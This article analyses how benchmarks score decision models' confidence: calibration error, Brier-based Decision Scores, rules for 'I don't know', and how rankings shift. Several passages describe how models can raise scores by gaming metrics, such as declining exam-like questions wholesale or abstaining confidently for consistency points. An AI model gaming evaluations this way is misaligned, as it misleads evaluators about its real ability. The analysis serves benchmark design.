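| Original | 67.5% | 0.299 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 68.6% | 0.074 |
| After reinforcement learning | 73.7% | 0.244 |

Yaldiz and colleagues write that reinforcement learning "produces extremely overconfident models", but their figures suggest that it mostly leaves existing overconfidence in place. Both the original model and the reinforcement-learning version give most answers a confidence near 1, so their ECE is close to their share of wrong answers (32.5% and 26.3%). The ECE fell because the model got more questions right. For all three models on all four data sets, two of which the models hadn't trained on, reinforcement learning left a lower ECE than the original model had and a higher one than supervised fine-tuning did.

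The two training objectives explain part of the difference. Supervised fine-tuning minimizes −ln p for the correct label, which is the log score, so it rewards well-calibrated probabilities. Reinforcement learning rewards only whether the answer is right, so lowering a model's confidence doesn't increase its reward. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the objective, because only the reinforcement-learning models learned to reason before answering. Some of their overconfidence probably comes from the reasoning itself, as in the ticket example.

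In principle, reinforcement learning could favour lines of reasoning that happen to end in a well-calibrated label. To check whether the original models produced any, the researchers sampled 64 responses to each question. They concluded that there were no calibrated responses to reinforce. They then changed the training to adjust the label's probability directly, which lowered the ECE by up to nine percentage points with little change in accuracy.

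On a leaderboard, this overconfidence could cancel most of the benefit of reasoning. Suppose each trained version in the table gave every question the same confidence, too high by exactly its ECE. The reinforcement-learning version's lead of 5.1 points in accuracy would shrink to one point in Decision Score, 74.2 against 73.2 for the supervised version. The supervised version's confidences actually vary more, so it might well score higher if that variation helps separate right answers from wrong ones.

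### Asking for a percentage, or asking again

Two other methods work with any text-writing model, even if its developer hides the token probabilities. One is to ask the model how confident it is. This requires extra text for every answer, which Yaldiz and colleagues consider too expensive and slow for many large-scale uses. The model generates the number as ordinary text, so it need not match the label probabilities. Models also tend to choose a few round numbers, and the wording of the request can greatly change a model's score, as it did for Llama 3.3 in tests by Wu and colleagues.

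The other method is to ask the same question several times and measure confidence as the share of replies that give the most common answer. This reveals uncertainty that written reasoning obscures. In the ticket example, the model chose billing in seven of ten attempts, so its confidence is 0.70.

With few samples, agreement overstates confidence. Suppose a model is evenly split between two answers and the tester samples four replies. All four agree with probability 1/8, three of four agree with probability 1/2, and they split two and two with probability 3/8. The average share of the most common answer is therefore

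1/8 × 1 + 1/2 × 0.75 + 3/8 × 0.5 = 0.69

although the model has no preference at all. More samples reduce this error, but the cost rises in proportion. By Artificial Analysis's figures, the text-writing version of GPT-6 Luna costs $1,530 per million tasks and takes about 11 seconds per task at its highest setting. Ten samples would cost up to $15,300, compared with $102 for the decision model Drex Max v1.1.

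More samples can't fix errors that a model makes consistently, because agreement between samples only measures how stable an answer is. A model that misinterprets "payout" may send the ticket to the wrong team in every sample and so get a confidence of 1.

None of these methods is best in every test. Agreement came first or last for Qwen3-32B, depending on how Merdjanovska and colleagues drew the curve. In the coherence tests by Li, He and Li, written probabilities worked better than label probabilities for Qwen3.8-27B. A tester who tried several methods and published only the best result for each model would favour the models that allow the most methods.

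### When there is only an answer

The simplest way to use a language model is to ask only for its answers. In an example from *Decision Models in Hugging Face* (Roy Gosthipaty and Lysandre, 2026), a customer who was charged twice writes in for a refund. A program asks a language model which team should handle the message, how urgent it is and whether the customer wants a refund, and the model returns structured answers. If the program doesn't also request probabilities, a benchmark has none to score.

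The tester can then leave the model out of the calibration results or assign it a default confidence, usually 1. A default of 1 makes the Decision Score equal to accuracy, which is 0.5 points lower than the score with honest confidence at 90% accuracy and 12.5 points lower at 50%. Even imperfectly calibrated confidence can beat the default. If q is the chance that an answer is right, any confidence strictly between 2q − 1 and 1 gives a higher expected score. That range is 0.80 to 1 at 90% accuracy and 0 to 1 at 50%.

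Text-writing models hold the top places on the Decision Index, with Claude Haiku 5.5 scoring 77 and GPT-6 Luna 76, compared with 73 for Drex Max. Artificial Analysis did not explain in its announcement where the text-writing models' confidence comes from. A diagram on its leaderboard shows a decision model returning a probability for every option and a language model returning only a parsed answer. According to the text beneath the diagram, having probabilities from decision models "lets us measure their calibration". This suggests that the benchmark gives text-writing models a default confidence of 1, but doesn't prove it, because a tester can also ask a model to include a percentage in its structured answer.

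If Artificial Analysis does use a default confidence of 1, the index understates how well these models could do. The effect is small on AA-Paperclip, where Haiku gets 92% of documents right and calibrated confidence would add about 0.3 points. The effect could be much larger on the two benchmarks of knowledge and hard reasoning, which together make up 30% of the index. A model that was right half the time on both would lose 12.5 points on each, or 3.75 points on the whole index, which is about as large as Haiku's lead over Drex Max.

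Readers can test for a default confidence of 1 by comparing a model's Decision Score with its accuracy on the same questions, because that default makes the two equal. The test works best on hard questions, where honest confidence would raise the score by several points, and when there is no "I don't know" option, which complicates the comparison.

### Multiplying 15 probabilities

A benchmark may also need one confidence for several answers together. AA-Paperclip multiplies the probabilities of the 15 answers about each document (five decisions and ten extracted facts). Reporting 0.99 instead of 0.97 for every answer therefore raises the document's confidence from 0.63 to 0.86. Rounding errors also compound, so if a service reports 0.996 as 1.00 for every answer, the document's confidence becomes 1 instead of 0.94.

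The product is the right number only if the errors are independent. Suppose a document has 15 answers, each with a 3% chance of being wrong. Without assuming independence, we know only that the chance of at least one error is between 3% and 45% (15 × 3%), so the chance of a perfect document is between 55% and 97%. The product, 63%, is near the bottom of that range.

Errors can easily cluster in real documents. If a model confuses the buyer with the seller on an invoice, it may get the names, the addresses and the decision about who owes money all wrong. For the same total number of errors, clustering puts them in fewer documents, so more documents are entirely right. The table shows what happens when a model is right on 97% of answers and correctly reports 0.97 confidence for each.

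| How the errors fall | Documents entirely right | Product | Decision Score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 63% | 0.63 | 0 |
| Three per failed document, on average | 85% | 0.63 | 2.3 |
| All 15 answers right or all 15 wrong | 97% | 0.63 | 5.7 |

Clustering of errors makes a well-calibrated model look underconfident and can make an overconfident one look well calibrated. In the middle row, a model that reported 0.99 for every answer would have a document confidence of 0.86, almost exactly its 85% success rate. It would lose almost nothing, while the model that correctly reported 0.97 would lose 2.3 points. The Decision Score is still proper for the document's confidence, but when errors cluster, multiplying the answer confidences can reward a model for overstating them.

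This doesn't happen if the model can identify the difficult documents. Suppose every answer is certain to be right in half the documents, and each answer in the other half has an independent 94% chance of being right. Overall accuracy is again 97%. A model that reports 1 for the easy documents and 0.94 for the hard ones gets products of 1 and 0.40, which are both correct. The product is wrong only when errors cluster in ways the model's probabilities don't reflect.

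Drex Max's published results show little sign that its errors cluster. It gets 97% of answers right, so if errors were independent, it would get every answer right on 63% of documents, which matches its actual result. It makes all five decisions correctly on 71% of documents and extracts all ten facts correctly on 88%. If errors in the two groups were independent, it would get both right on 0.71 × 0.88 = 62% of documents, close to the actual 63%. Haiku gets 99% of answers right. If its errors were independent, it would get every answer right on 86% of documents, but it actually does so on 92%. Its errors may cluster, or its accuracy may be 99.45%, which rounds to 99% and would give 92% without clustering.

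## How should "I don't know" be scored?

Even a well-calibrated model can't answer every question, and some benchmarks let it choose "I don't know." The Decision Index offers this option in AA-Omniscience-Decision, which tests knowledge, and in HLE-MultiChoice, which uses multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam. These two tests make up 30% of the index, so the score given for "I don't know" can move a model several places in the ranking.

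A designer can count an abstention as wrong, give it zero points while right answers earn points and wrong answers lose them, count it as right when the question has no answer, or treat it as low confidence in every real option. The table applies these rules to the earlier test of 100 four-option questions. The model knows the answers to 60 and can either decline the other 40 or guess at random.

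| How "I don't know" counts | Model declines 40 | Guesses, stating 25% | Guesses, stating 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| As wrong | 60 | 70 | 70 |
| As zero, with 3 points off for a wrong answer | 60 | −20 | −20 |
| As low confidence (Decision Score) | 80 | 81.3 | 70 |
| As right, if the 40 questions have no answer | 100 | 60 | 60 |

Of these rules, only the Decision Score uses the stated confidence, so only it distinguishes an honest guess from a bluff.

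### Questions that have no answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Meta, counts abstention as the right response to questions that lack necessary information. In one example, a dog's owner writes that a vet prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give. The owner doesn't mention the dog's weight, so the only good response is to say that it is missing.

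It combines 20 data sets with more than 35,000 questions. Some have answers, while others lack information, rest on a false premise, depend on opinion or have no known answer. The researchers made some of the unanswerable questions by deleting the background from mathematics and science problems, leaving only the final question. A small language model judged whether each response was an abstention, and agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample.

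The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. Across the 20 models tested, recall ranged from almost perfect on a set of known unknowns to almost zero on a set of medical questions. Size hardly helped, since Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters did about as well as the 8-billion version. Training in reasoning reduced abstention, and two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from. When one of them was allowed to reason for longer, its accuracy rose but its abstention stayed flat or fell. Its written reasoning often contained doubts that were missing from the final answer.

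These models, which include GPT-4o and o1, are now old, so their levels are weak evidence about current models. The effect of reasoning may well persist, because rewarding correct final answers in training does not encourage a model to decline to answer.

A model can get 100% recall by declining every question. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also report precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate, and F1, which balances the two. F1 only partly fixes the problem. If half the questions are unanswerable, a model that declines everything has a precision of 50% and an F1 of 0.67. A model that declines half of the unanswerable questions and none of the answerable ones also gets 0.67, although it is far more useful.

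The rule also works better when the question lacks necessary information than when the model lacks knowledge. A model loses precision if it declines an answerable question because it doesn't know the answer, even if it could only have guessed.

### A stated reward and penalty

For questions that do have answers, a designer can use the penalties described earlier, which make answering worthwhile only above a certain confidence. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) tested whether text-writing models follow that threshold when the prompt states the points. With 1 point for a right answer and −8 for a wrong one, a model should answer only if it is at least 89% sure. With 8 points for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, it should answer whenever it is at least 11% sure, so even a random guess is worthwhile on a four-option question.

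Under the harsh rule, three models refused only 5% to 22% of the hard science questions in GPQA. The researchers then kept the same scoring but replaced the questions with a pure gamble, in which one of four identical boxes holds a prize. The models refused to open a box 97% to 100% of the time. In samples of 100 responses, 95 of the gamble responses included expected-value calculations, compared with only 4 of the science responses. The models could do the arithmetic but rarely used it when they also had a problem to solve.

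Splitting the work into three requests helped. The model first answered, then stated its confidence, then decided whether to submit the answer. The table gives average scores for six models under the harsh rule, on a scale where 1 means every answer is right and 0 means the model refused every question.

| Prompt | MMLU (general knowledge) | MedQA (medicine) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No points stated, no option to refuse | −0.41 | −0.62 | −3.66 |
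| Points stated | −0.36 | −0.57 | −3.47 |
| Points stated, three requests | 0.01 | −0.16 | −1.31 |

On GPQA, all six models scored below zero with every prompt, even with a milder penalty of 4, so they would have scored higher by refusing every question. The six were from GPT-4o's generation, but *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* reports that two early reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, also needed the separate requests.

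With a decision model, the last of the three requests is unnecessary, because a program can apply the threshold itself.

### Rewarding doubt that points to "I don't know"

A decision model can also put part of its probability on "I don't know" and the rest on real options. Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, proposes a score for this case:

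DCS = (probability of the right option − total probability of the wrong options) × (1 − probability of "I don't know")

The Distributional Correctness Score (DCS) runs from −1 for a confident wrong answer to 1 for a confident right answer, and a full abstention scores 0. Suppose two models both assign a probability of 0.40 to the right option. One puts 0.59 on wrong options and 0.01 on "I don't know", and scores −0.19. The other puts 0.21 on wrong options and 0.39 on "I don't know", and scores 0.12. The Decision Score gives both models 82 because it depends only on the chosen answer. Burns reasonably argues that the second model is safer, since more of its doubt appears as probability on "I don't know".

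The trouble is what the score rewards. Let q₁, q₂ and so on be the real chances of the options, a₁, a₂ and so on the probabilities the model states for them, and i the probability it states for "I don't know". Option 1 adds a₁ when it is right and subtracts a₁ when it is wrong, so its average contribution is a₁(2q₁ − 1), and

expected DCS = (1 − i) × [a₁(2q₁ − 1) + a₂(2q₂ − 1) + …]

Putting probability on any option with a real chance below 50% lowers the average score. The best strategy is to put 100% on an option that is more likely than not, if there is one, and otherwise to put 100% on "I don't know". If the real chance of a yes is 60%, a model that states 60% yes and 40% no scores 0.04 on average, while one that states 100% yes scores 0.20. Burns allows different weights for right and wrong answers, which moves the 50% cutoff, but the best strategy is still all-or-nothing.

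Burns acknowledges this and calls the score "intentionally not a proper scoring rule", arguing that a factual question has one definite answer, so it makes no sense to ask how often each option is right. This seems mistaken for decision models. Although a single question has no frequency, we can measure how often a thousand answers given at 80% are right, and a program with a threshold relies on that frequency. A model trained on DCS would return only zeros and ones, as would one trained on the linear score.

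Burns scored six small models on 12 benchmarks. Their average scores, multiplied by 100, ranged from −21.6 to −7.9, so a model that always answered "I don't know" would have come first with 0. DialoGPT-Medium had the worst average of the six but the best score on GPQA, where it scored −21.6 and the others scored between −39 and −45.

The negative scores, which Burns takes as a sign of hallucination, come partly from the number of options. A model that spreads its probability evenly over the real options and "I don't know" scores 0 with two real options, −32 with four and −66 with ten. Every model scored between −0.1 and 3.3 on PIQA and Winogrande, which have two options, and between −62 and −35 on MMLU Pro, which has up to ten. Negative scores like these can come from a model that is confused but doesn't express it through "I don't know", as well as from one that is confidently wrong.

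### What an abstention earns in the Decision Score

The Decision Index uses the same kind of probabilities but treats abstention as low confidence. Its formula is 50 × (1 + c − (p − c)²), where p is the probability of the chosen answer, and Artificial Analysis specifies that probability on "I don't know" lowers p. Suppose a model assigns 0.70 to "I don't know" and 0.20 to the real option it rates most likely. If that option counts as the chosen answer, p is 0.20, and the model scores 68 if the option is right and 48 if it is wrong. If the model assigns all its probability to "I don't know", p is 0 and the score is 50 in both cases.

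A model that always abstains therefore gets 50, which is higher than the score of any model whose Brier score exceeds its accuracy. For example, a model that gets 20% of answers right and always states 60% confidence has a Brier score of 0.32 and a Decision Score of 44, so it would score higher if it always abstained.

Abstaining scores 50. If an answer has a real chance q of being right and the model states p, its expected score is 50 × (1 + 2pq − p²), which is above 50 whenever p is less than 2q. Abstaining therefore helps a model only if its stated confidence is more than twice its real chance of being right. A model that states its real chance never gains by abstaining, but it loses little by doing so on hard questions. With a 20% chance of being right, an answer stated at 20% confidence earns 2 points more than an abstention, while one stated at full confidence earns 30 fewer. A developer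 who can't fix a model's overconfidence can limit the damage to its score by teaching it to abstain, with little to lose on hard questions.

Giving 50 points for "I don't know" is reasonable, since an answer that the program never uses also scores 50. Artificial Analysis words the option in ten different ways, which makes it harder for a model to earn those points by recognizing one familiar phrase.

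### Snap 1.3 on Humanity's Last Exam

On 7 December 2026, Subquadratic's Snap 1.3 became the top decision model on the Decision Index with a score of 77, up from 73 for Snap 1.2. Its score on HLE-MultiChoice rose even though its accuracy fell from 9% to 2%, according to Artificial Analysis's *SubQ Snap 1.3 scores 77 on the Decision Index v2.1* (2026). It attempted 22% of the questions, down from 50% for Snap 1.2.

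The Decision Score depends on accuracy minus the Brier score, so the Brier score must have fallen by more than 0.07 to outweigh the lost accuracy.

| Per 100 questions | Snap 1.2 | Snap 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Declined | 50 | 78 |
| Attempted and right | 9 | 2 |
| Attempted and wrong | 41 | 20 |
| Share of attempts that were right | 18% | 9% |

The share of attempts that were right halved from Snap 1.2 to Snap 1.3, although a more cautious model would be expected to keep its best answers and get a larger share right. Rounding can't explain the drop, since the true figures lie between 17% and 19% for Snap 1.2 and between 7% and 12% for Snap 1.3. Snap 1.3 made 28 fewer attempts and gave 7 fewer right answers, which is a success rate of 25% for the missing attempts. If Snap 1.3 attempted only questions that Snap 1.2 had also attempted, and gave the same answers, then the answers it dropped were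 right more often than the ones it kept.

The score could still rise, depending on the confidence stated. If both versions assign all their probability to "I don't know" when they decline, and state the same confidence p on every attempt, the score is 50 + 50 × (2p × accuracy − p² × share attempted).

| Confidence on every attempt | Snap 1.2 | Snap 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50.8 | 50.0 |
| 0.5 | 48.3 | 48.3 |
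| 0.8 | 41.2 | 44.6 |
| 1 | 34.0 | 41.0 |

On these assumptions, Snap 1.3 scores higher than Snap 1.2 only if the confidence is above 0.5, even though at most 18% of the attempts are right. Real confidences vary, and Snap 1.3 may also have become less confident on its attempts. But the most likely explanation is that Snap 1.2 was badly overconfident on these questions and Snap 1.3 makes fewer confident guesses. If so, both versions probably scored worse than a model that declined every question.

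Users benefit from Snap 1.3's restraint. Per 100 questions, it makes 21 fewer mistakes than the old version but gives 7 fewer right answers. Suppose a check takes one minute and a mistake wastes m minutes. The 7 right answers would have saved 7 minutes, and the 21 mistakes would have lost 21 × (m − 1) minutes. The new version therefore saves time whenever m is above 1⅓, which must be the case for nearly everyone with questions this hard.

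The objection is that the index uses HLE-MultiChoice to test reasoning, but a model can raise its score by reasoning less. A developer could train a model to decline anything that looks like an exam question, without teaching it to tell which ones it would get right. Snap 1.3's lower success rate is consistent with such training but doesn't prove that it happened.

Both arguments seem right. The score correctly reflects that the model does less damage, but "reasoning" is the wrong label for what it measures in models at this level. A model that answered half of the questions correctly, with an honest 50% confidence each time, would score 62.5, far more than a model can score by abstaining. Until decision models get closer to that, HLE-MultiChoice mostly measures how well they avoid bluffing. Artificial Analysis shows accuracy and a "non-hallucination rate" separately from the score, so readers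 can see this.

The effect on the overall index was small. Snap 1.3 gained 11 points on AA-Symmetry (weighted 15%) and 6 on AA-Paperclip (weighted 30%), which together account for about 3.5 of the roughly 4 points it gained overall. But it led the next model by only about one point, so even a small contribution from abstention could have decided first place.

That next model, Liquid AI's d1.3-ultra, had taken the lead nine days earlier. 商傳媒's *Liquid AI發表新模型d1.3-ultra 登頂第三方決策基準測試* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, gives its index score as 76.43, ahead of Base Labs' Bison 31B at 75.88. d1.3-ultra was less willing than its predecessor to decline knowledge questions or pass them to a person, yet its score on AA-Omniscience-Decision rose from 60.80 to 66.25. At a weight of 15%, that gain added 0.82 points to the index, more than the model's lead of 0.55. The report attributes the gain largely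 to better knowledge retrieval, and suggests that Bison, which its developer built to escalate when it can't confirm an answer, may still suit a strict gatekeeping role better.

### Consistently not knowing

AA-Symmetry rewards abstention much more strongly. It takes 120 questions and produces 440 variations by reordering the options, swapping their labels or negating yes-or-no questions. A question scores 0 if the model's most probable option changes between its forms. Otherwise, the score depends on how much that option's probability moves. Artificial Analysis corrects each probability for chance, as described earlier, and subtracts the range of the results from 1. With K options, this simplifies to

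score = 1 − (highest p − lowest p) / (1 − 1/K)

If a model gives the same option probabilities of 0.90, 0.84 and 0.78 in three forms of a four-option question, it scores 1 − 0.12/0.75 = 0.84, or 84 on the published scale. On a yes-or-no question, the same probabilities score 76, because the top option's probability can only vary between 0.5 and 1.

This formula doesn't use the right answer, so a model that puts 0.99 on "I don't know" every time scores 100. Abstaining also lets a model avoid negation, the hardest part of the test. When a tester negates a yes-or-no question, the correct answer switches from yes to no, and a model that misreads the negation gets 0. This measure counts "I don't know" as correct however the tester words the question. The open models in Feng's coherence tests also did worst on negation.

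Baseten's models led the first version of AA-Symmetry, with 96 for Mammoth 27B and 93 for Elephant 9B. Artificial Analysis attributed these scores to the models abstaining often and with high confidence across the variations. Mammoth kept the same answer on 99% of questions, compared with 91% for Drex Max and 67% for Clef. Its answers were consistent, but when it abstained, a user who wanted a decision would not have received one.

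In version 1.1, Snap 1.3 leads with 92, up from 81 for Snap 1.2. Because the version changed, its 92 isn't directly comparable with Mammoth's 96. Artificial Analysis also reports that Snap 1.3 is consistent on 69% of questions, up from 53%. This can't be the share of questions on which its top option stays the same, because every other question would score 0 and the total could not exceed 69. A question probably counts as consistent only if the confidence stays nearly constant as well. Given Snap's behaviour on HLE-MultiChoice, more frequent abstention may have helped it here too, but the published figures aren't enough to tell.

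If every AA-Symmetry question has an "I don't know" option, a model that always chose it with certainty would earn 30 of 45 index points without answering anything. It would get all 15 points on AA-Symmetry and 7.5 on each of the two benchmarks with an option to decline. A better consistency score would cover only the questions a model answers and be reported with the share it answered, so that a model couldn't appear consistent by answering only a few easy ones.

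## How much do rankings change when confidence counts?

Scoring confidence mostly reorders models that are already close in accuracy. It rarely lifts a weak model above a strong one, but the top models on leaderboards have similar scores, so a small change can affect which one ranks first.

### Two models that trade places

Model K gets 75% of its answers right and always states 100% confidence, so its Decision Score equals its accuracy, 75.0. Model L gets 70% right. On half of the questions it states 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time, and on the other half it states 50% confidence and is right half the time. When the stated confidence matches the probability q of being right, an answer scores 50 × (1 + q²) on average. Model L therefore scores 90.5 on the first half and 62.5 on the second, or 76.5 overall, and ranks above Model K despite making more mistakes.

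Recalibration, which adjusts a model's probabilities afterwards using labelled examples, reverses the order again. Model K's probability is always 1, so the adjustment replaces it with 0.75 and raises the score to 50 × (1 + 0.75²) = 78.1. This adjustment needs very little data. Estimating Model K's accuracy from 100 labelled answers, instead of knowing it exactly, lowers the score by 0.09 points on average. With 20 answers, the average loss is 0.5 points, and Model K still leads.

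The table can help a buyer decide which ranking to use. It gives the minutes saved per 100 questions compared with checking every answer by hand, again assuming that a check takes one minute.

| A mistake wastes | Model K as delivered | Model K recalibrated | Model L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| 3 minutes | 25 | 25 | 35 |
| 5 minutes | −25 | 0 | 25 |
| 20 minutes | −400 | 0 | 0 |

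Model K is the better choice only if a mistake wastes less than 2.5 minutes. Recalibration keeps it from doing harm because the program stops acting on its answers. However, a single confidence value can't show which answers are safer. Model K's 1.6-point lead after recalibration comes entirely from thresholds below 0.6.

A buyer who will use the probabilities as the service returns them should therefore compare the scores as delivered, while a buyer with labelled examples should recalibrate every candidate before comparing them. In either case, the most important comparison is at the buyer's own threshold, where the ranking can differ from the Decision Score rankings both before and after recalibration.

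Like the second buyer, Husain and Saha chose a separate threshold for each of six decision models on their 100 apartment-leasing logs. Liquid AI's d1 and Cloudflare's Clef-flash gained more from this than the three strongest models, so the default threshold of 0.50 had exaggerated the gaps between those two and the leaders. The two still fell short of the researchers' requirements that at least 80% of flagged logs contain an error and that the model flag at least 80% of the logs with errors.

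### Reversals on the Decision Index

Clef and Celeris-1.1 Decision, which tied at 54.5 on AA-Paperclip, resemble Models K and L. Clef passed more documents (36% against 24%), but Artificial Analysis measured a worse Brier score for it (0.27 against 0.15).

If Clef had stated 36% confidence on every document, its Brier score would have been 0.36 × 0.64 = 0.23. That constant would have been more useful than its actual confidences and would have raised its Decision Score to 56.5. Celeris's actual confidences were more useful than a constant 24%, which would have given it a Brier score of 0.18. This crude recalibration would put Clef two points ahead of Celeris, although a user could recalibrate Celeris too. A model whose answers nobody uses scores 50, so neither model is much help on these documents as delivered.

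The order also changed near the top of the whole index. GLiDE v1.2, from Fastino Labs, led Nace AI's Drex Max v1.1 by 60 to 58 on what Artificial Analysis calls "headline metrics", a weighted average that covers accuracy and, through AA-Symmetry, consistency. Drex Max was narrowly ahead on the Decision Index, where both scores round to 73. On an ordinary benchmark, two percentage points of accuracy add one point to the Decision Score, so a model that trails by that much can take the lead if its Brier score is just over 0.02 lower.

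By December, the two rankings agreed at the top. Snap 1.3, d1.3-ultra and Bison 31B scored 77, 76 and 76 on the index, and 64, 64 and 63 on the headline metrics, according to Artificial Analysis. Better confidence still contributed to Snap's rise. Its pass rate on AA-Paperclip went from 62% to 69%, which would raise its Decision Score there by 3.5 points, but the score rose by 6. The other 2.5 points must have come from a lower Brier score.

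Rankings should reverse more often on hard benchmarks, where honest confidence adds most to the score. An honest model with 50% accuracy ties with an always-certain one with 62.5% accuracy, but an honest model with 90% accuracy ties with an always-certain one with only 90.5%.

### Three orders from one benchmark

*General Decision Models* (Duan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracy, ECE and the Brier score over all options for the same 25 configurations. Its benchmark, JEVal, has 11,257 questions in English and Chinese from 36 data sets, on subjects such as law, medicine and the use of software tools. The three measures cover the 10,938 questions that ask for a choice or a yes-or-no answer. The table shows the eight most accurate configurations and one much weaker model, with each one's rank among all 25.

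| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score, all options |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 80.9% (1st) | 0.116 (15th) | 0.297 (3rd) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, reasoning | 80.4% (2nd) | 0.078 (9th) | 0.316 (5th) |
| GPT-6 Sol | 79.9% (3rd) | 0.131 (18th) | 0.322 (7th) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reasoning | 79.7% (4th) | 0.145 (19th) | 0.382 (9th) |
| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning | 79.5% (5th) | 0.101 (12th) | 0.319 (6th) |
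| SII-Decision-27B | 79.2% (6th) | 0.015 (1st) | 0.279 (1st) |
| Jev | 78.4% (7th) | 0.053 (6th) | 0.287 (2nd) |
| Kev-27B | 77.2% (8th) | 0.036 (4th) | 0.304 (4th) |
| Intern-Decision-2B | 55.7% (19th) | 0.021 (3rd) | 0.553 (18th) |

Text-writing models take the first five places by accuracy, and decision models take the rest. Ranking by Brier score instead puts decision models in three of the first four places.

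A rank correlation is 1 when two orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Across all 25 configurations, the rank correlation between accuracy and the Brier score is 0.91, so counting confidence leaves the overall order largely intact. Between accuracy and ECE, it is only 0.14. A buyer shouldn't rank models by ECE, since Intern-Decision-2B comes third on that measure while getting 44% of its answers wrong. Among the eight most accurate configurations, the correlation between accuracy and the Brier score is −0.33. Their accuracies are within four percentage points of each other, and differences in confidence easily outweigh these small gaps.

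Duan and colleagues were ranking their own model, SII-Decision-27B, which comes first on two of the three measures. They trained it on public data sets, which may have helped it on JEVal, since JEVal also draws on public data sets. On newly constructed questions, however, it still beat its untrained version by about seven percentage points. The researchers' stake in their own model also can't explain why Jev and Kev-27B, which others built, rise in the ranking when confidence counts.

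Two details of the scoring affect the comparison. The text-writing models wrote out their probabilities as numbers, so some of their overconfidence may come from that method. Also, an invalid reply counts as wrong for accuracy but is left out of the ECE and the Brier score. If invalid replies were more common on hard questions, leaving them out would make these two scores look better for the models that produced them. Text-writing models are more likely to produce invalid replies, so this probably doesn't explain why decision models do better.

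In a test outside JEVal, the researchers gave eight configurations 100 questions where the text determines the exact probability of each of four options, as with a draw from a box of known contents. Jev tied for first place by picking the most likely option every time. But it gave that option an average probability of 89% when the true average was 36%, the largest error of the eight. Qwen3.8-27B without reasoning picked the most likely option 98 times and misjudged its probability by only 2.9 percentage points on average. An overstatement as large as Jev's lowers the Decision Score by at least 14 points, enough to put a model below one that always abstains.

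Questions that spell out the odds are unusual, and Jev's ECE of only 0.053 on JEVal suggests that its weakness is specific to them. Even so, the test's rankings almost completely reverse between two measures of the same answers.

### Adding speed and cost

Some leaderboards also include speed and cost in the score, and that can matter far more than confidence. Benchmark Heaven's *Jev-class decision models* (2026) presents version 1.2 of JevBench (again, not Feng's coherence test). It gave 21 systems 534 decisions in September 2026 and ranked 17 of them. Each system gets up to 100 points for intelligence (a weighted accuracy), calibration, speed and cost. The overall score is the geometric mean of the four:

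score = (intelligence × calibration × speed × cost)^(1/4)

A low value on one axis lowers a geometric mean more than it lowers an ordinary average. The last column of the table shows the order recomputed from the published rounded figures for intelligence and calibration alone.

| System | Intelligence | Calibration | Speed | Cost | Official place | Place on the first two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
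| Jev | 90 | 83 | 83 | 52 | 1 | 3 |
| SemIf | 86 | 73 | 84 | 59 | 2 | 5 |
| djev | 88 | 65 | 91 | 58 | 3 | 7 |
| Laya | 63 | 62 | 71 | 86 | 4 | 13 |
| openjev-sglang | 89 | 77 | 77 | 36 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97 | 90 | 78 | 28 | 11 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 90 | 68 | 82 | 27 | 14 | 6 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 96 | 97 | 72 | 17 | 15 | 1 |

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a text-writing model, rises from fifteenth to first, and Laya falls from fourth to thirteenth. Across the 17 systems, the new order has a rank correlation of 0.90 with the ranking by intelligence alone and 0.28 with the official ranking. Adding calibration to accuracy changes a few positions, while adding speed and cost changes most of them.

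Calibration still determines which model comes first in the official ranking. Without it, djev ranks first on the geometric mean of the other three axes, and Jev ranks about fourth. Djev's probabilities are experimental and uncalibrated, according to its documentation.

DeepSeek ranks low mainly because of its price. If it had Jev's cost score of 52, its overall score would be about 76.8, above Jev's 75.4. DeepSeek costs $0.59 per thousand decisions, $0.55 more than Jev at $0.04. If an employee costs $30 an hour, a misrouted ticket that wastes four minutes costs $2, so DeepSeek makes up for its higher price if it prevents one more mistake than Jev in about 3,600 decisions. The official order gives far too much weight to price for a company with costly mistakes, but it makes more sense for someone who labels millions of film reviews and can tolerate some errors.

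A composite score like this reflects how a model is priced and served as much as the model itself. The fast tier of classifier.dev, a service that runs Jev, scored 84.8, which is 9.4 points more than Jev. Most of the gain came from an estimated price of $0.0033 per thousand decisions. Benchmark Heaven left the fast tier out of the ranking to avoid listing Jev twice. Many other systems' costs are also estimates, and Benchmark Heaven doubled the measured response times of self-hosted systems to approximate a busy server. Jev led SemIf by 0.7 points, so different assumptions could have changed the winner.

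By early October, Jev had fallen to third place on JevBench with 72.1, behind Cygnet at 73.7 and Winnow-12B at 73.2, according to *Jev와 유사한 오픈소스 결정 모델에 대한 정리* (2026), a Korean forum post that compares the leaderboards. But Jev was ahead of every open model on a separate index of 38 benchmarks that a Hugging Face engineer runs, with 57.91 to the best open model's 57.44.

### Certainty in pairwise rankings

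Many leaderboards for text-writing models use pairwise comparisons. Two models respond to the same input, one of them wins, and a formula turns all the wins and losses into a ranking. The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every model a strength and sets the chance that the first beats the second to

strength of the first / (strength of the first + strength of the second)

A pairwise ranking rewards overconfidence if the winner of each comparison is the model that puts more probability on the right answer. Suppose a calibrated model states 0.90 on every yes-or-no question and is right 90% of the time, and a copy gives the same answers but states 1. The copy wins whenever the answer is right, so it wins 90% of the comparisons and is rated nine times as strong. Yet its Brier score is worse, at 0.10 against 0.09. Pairwise comparisons don't measure the size of each win, so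 the copy's one large loss in every ten questions, on average, counts no more than any of its nine small wins.

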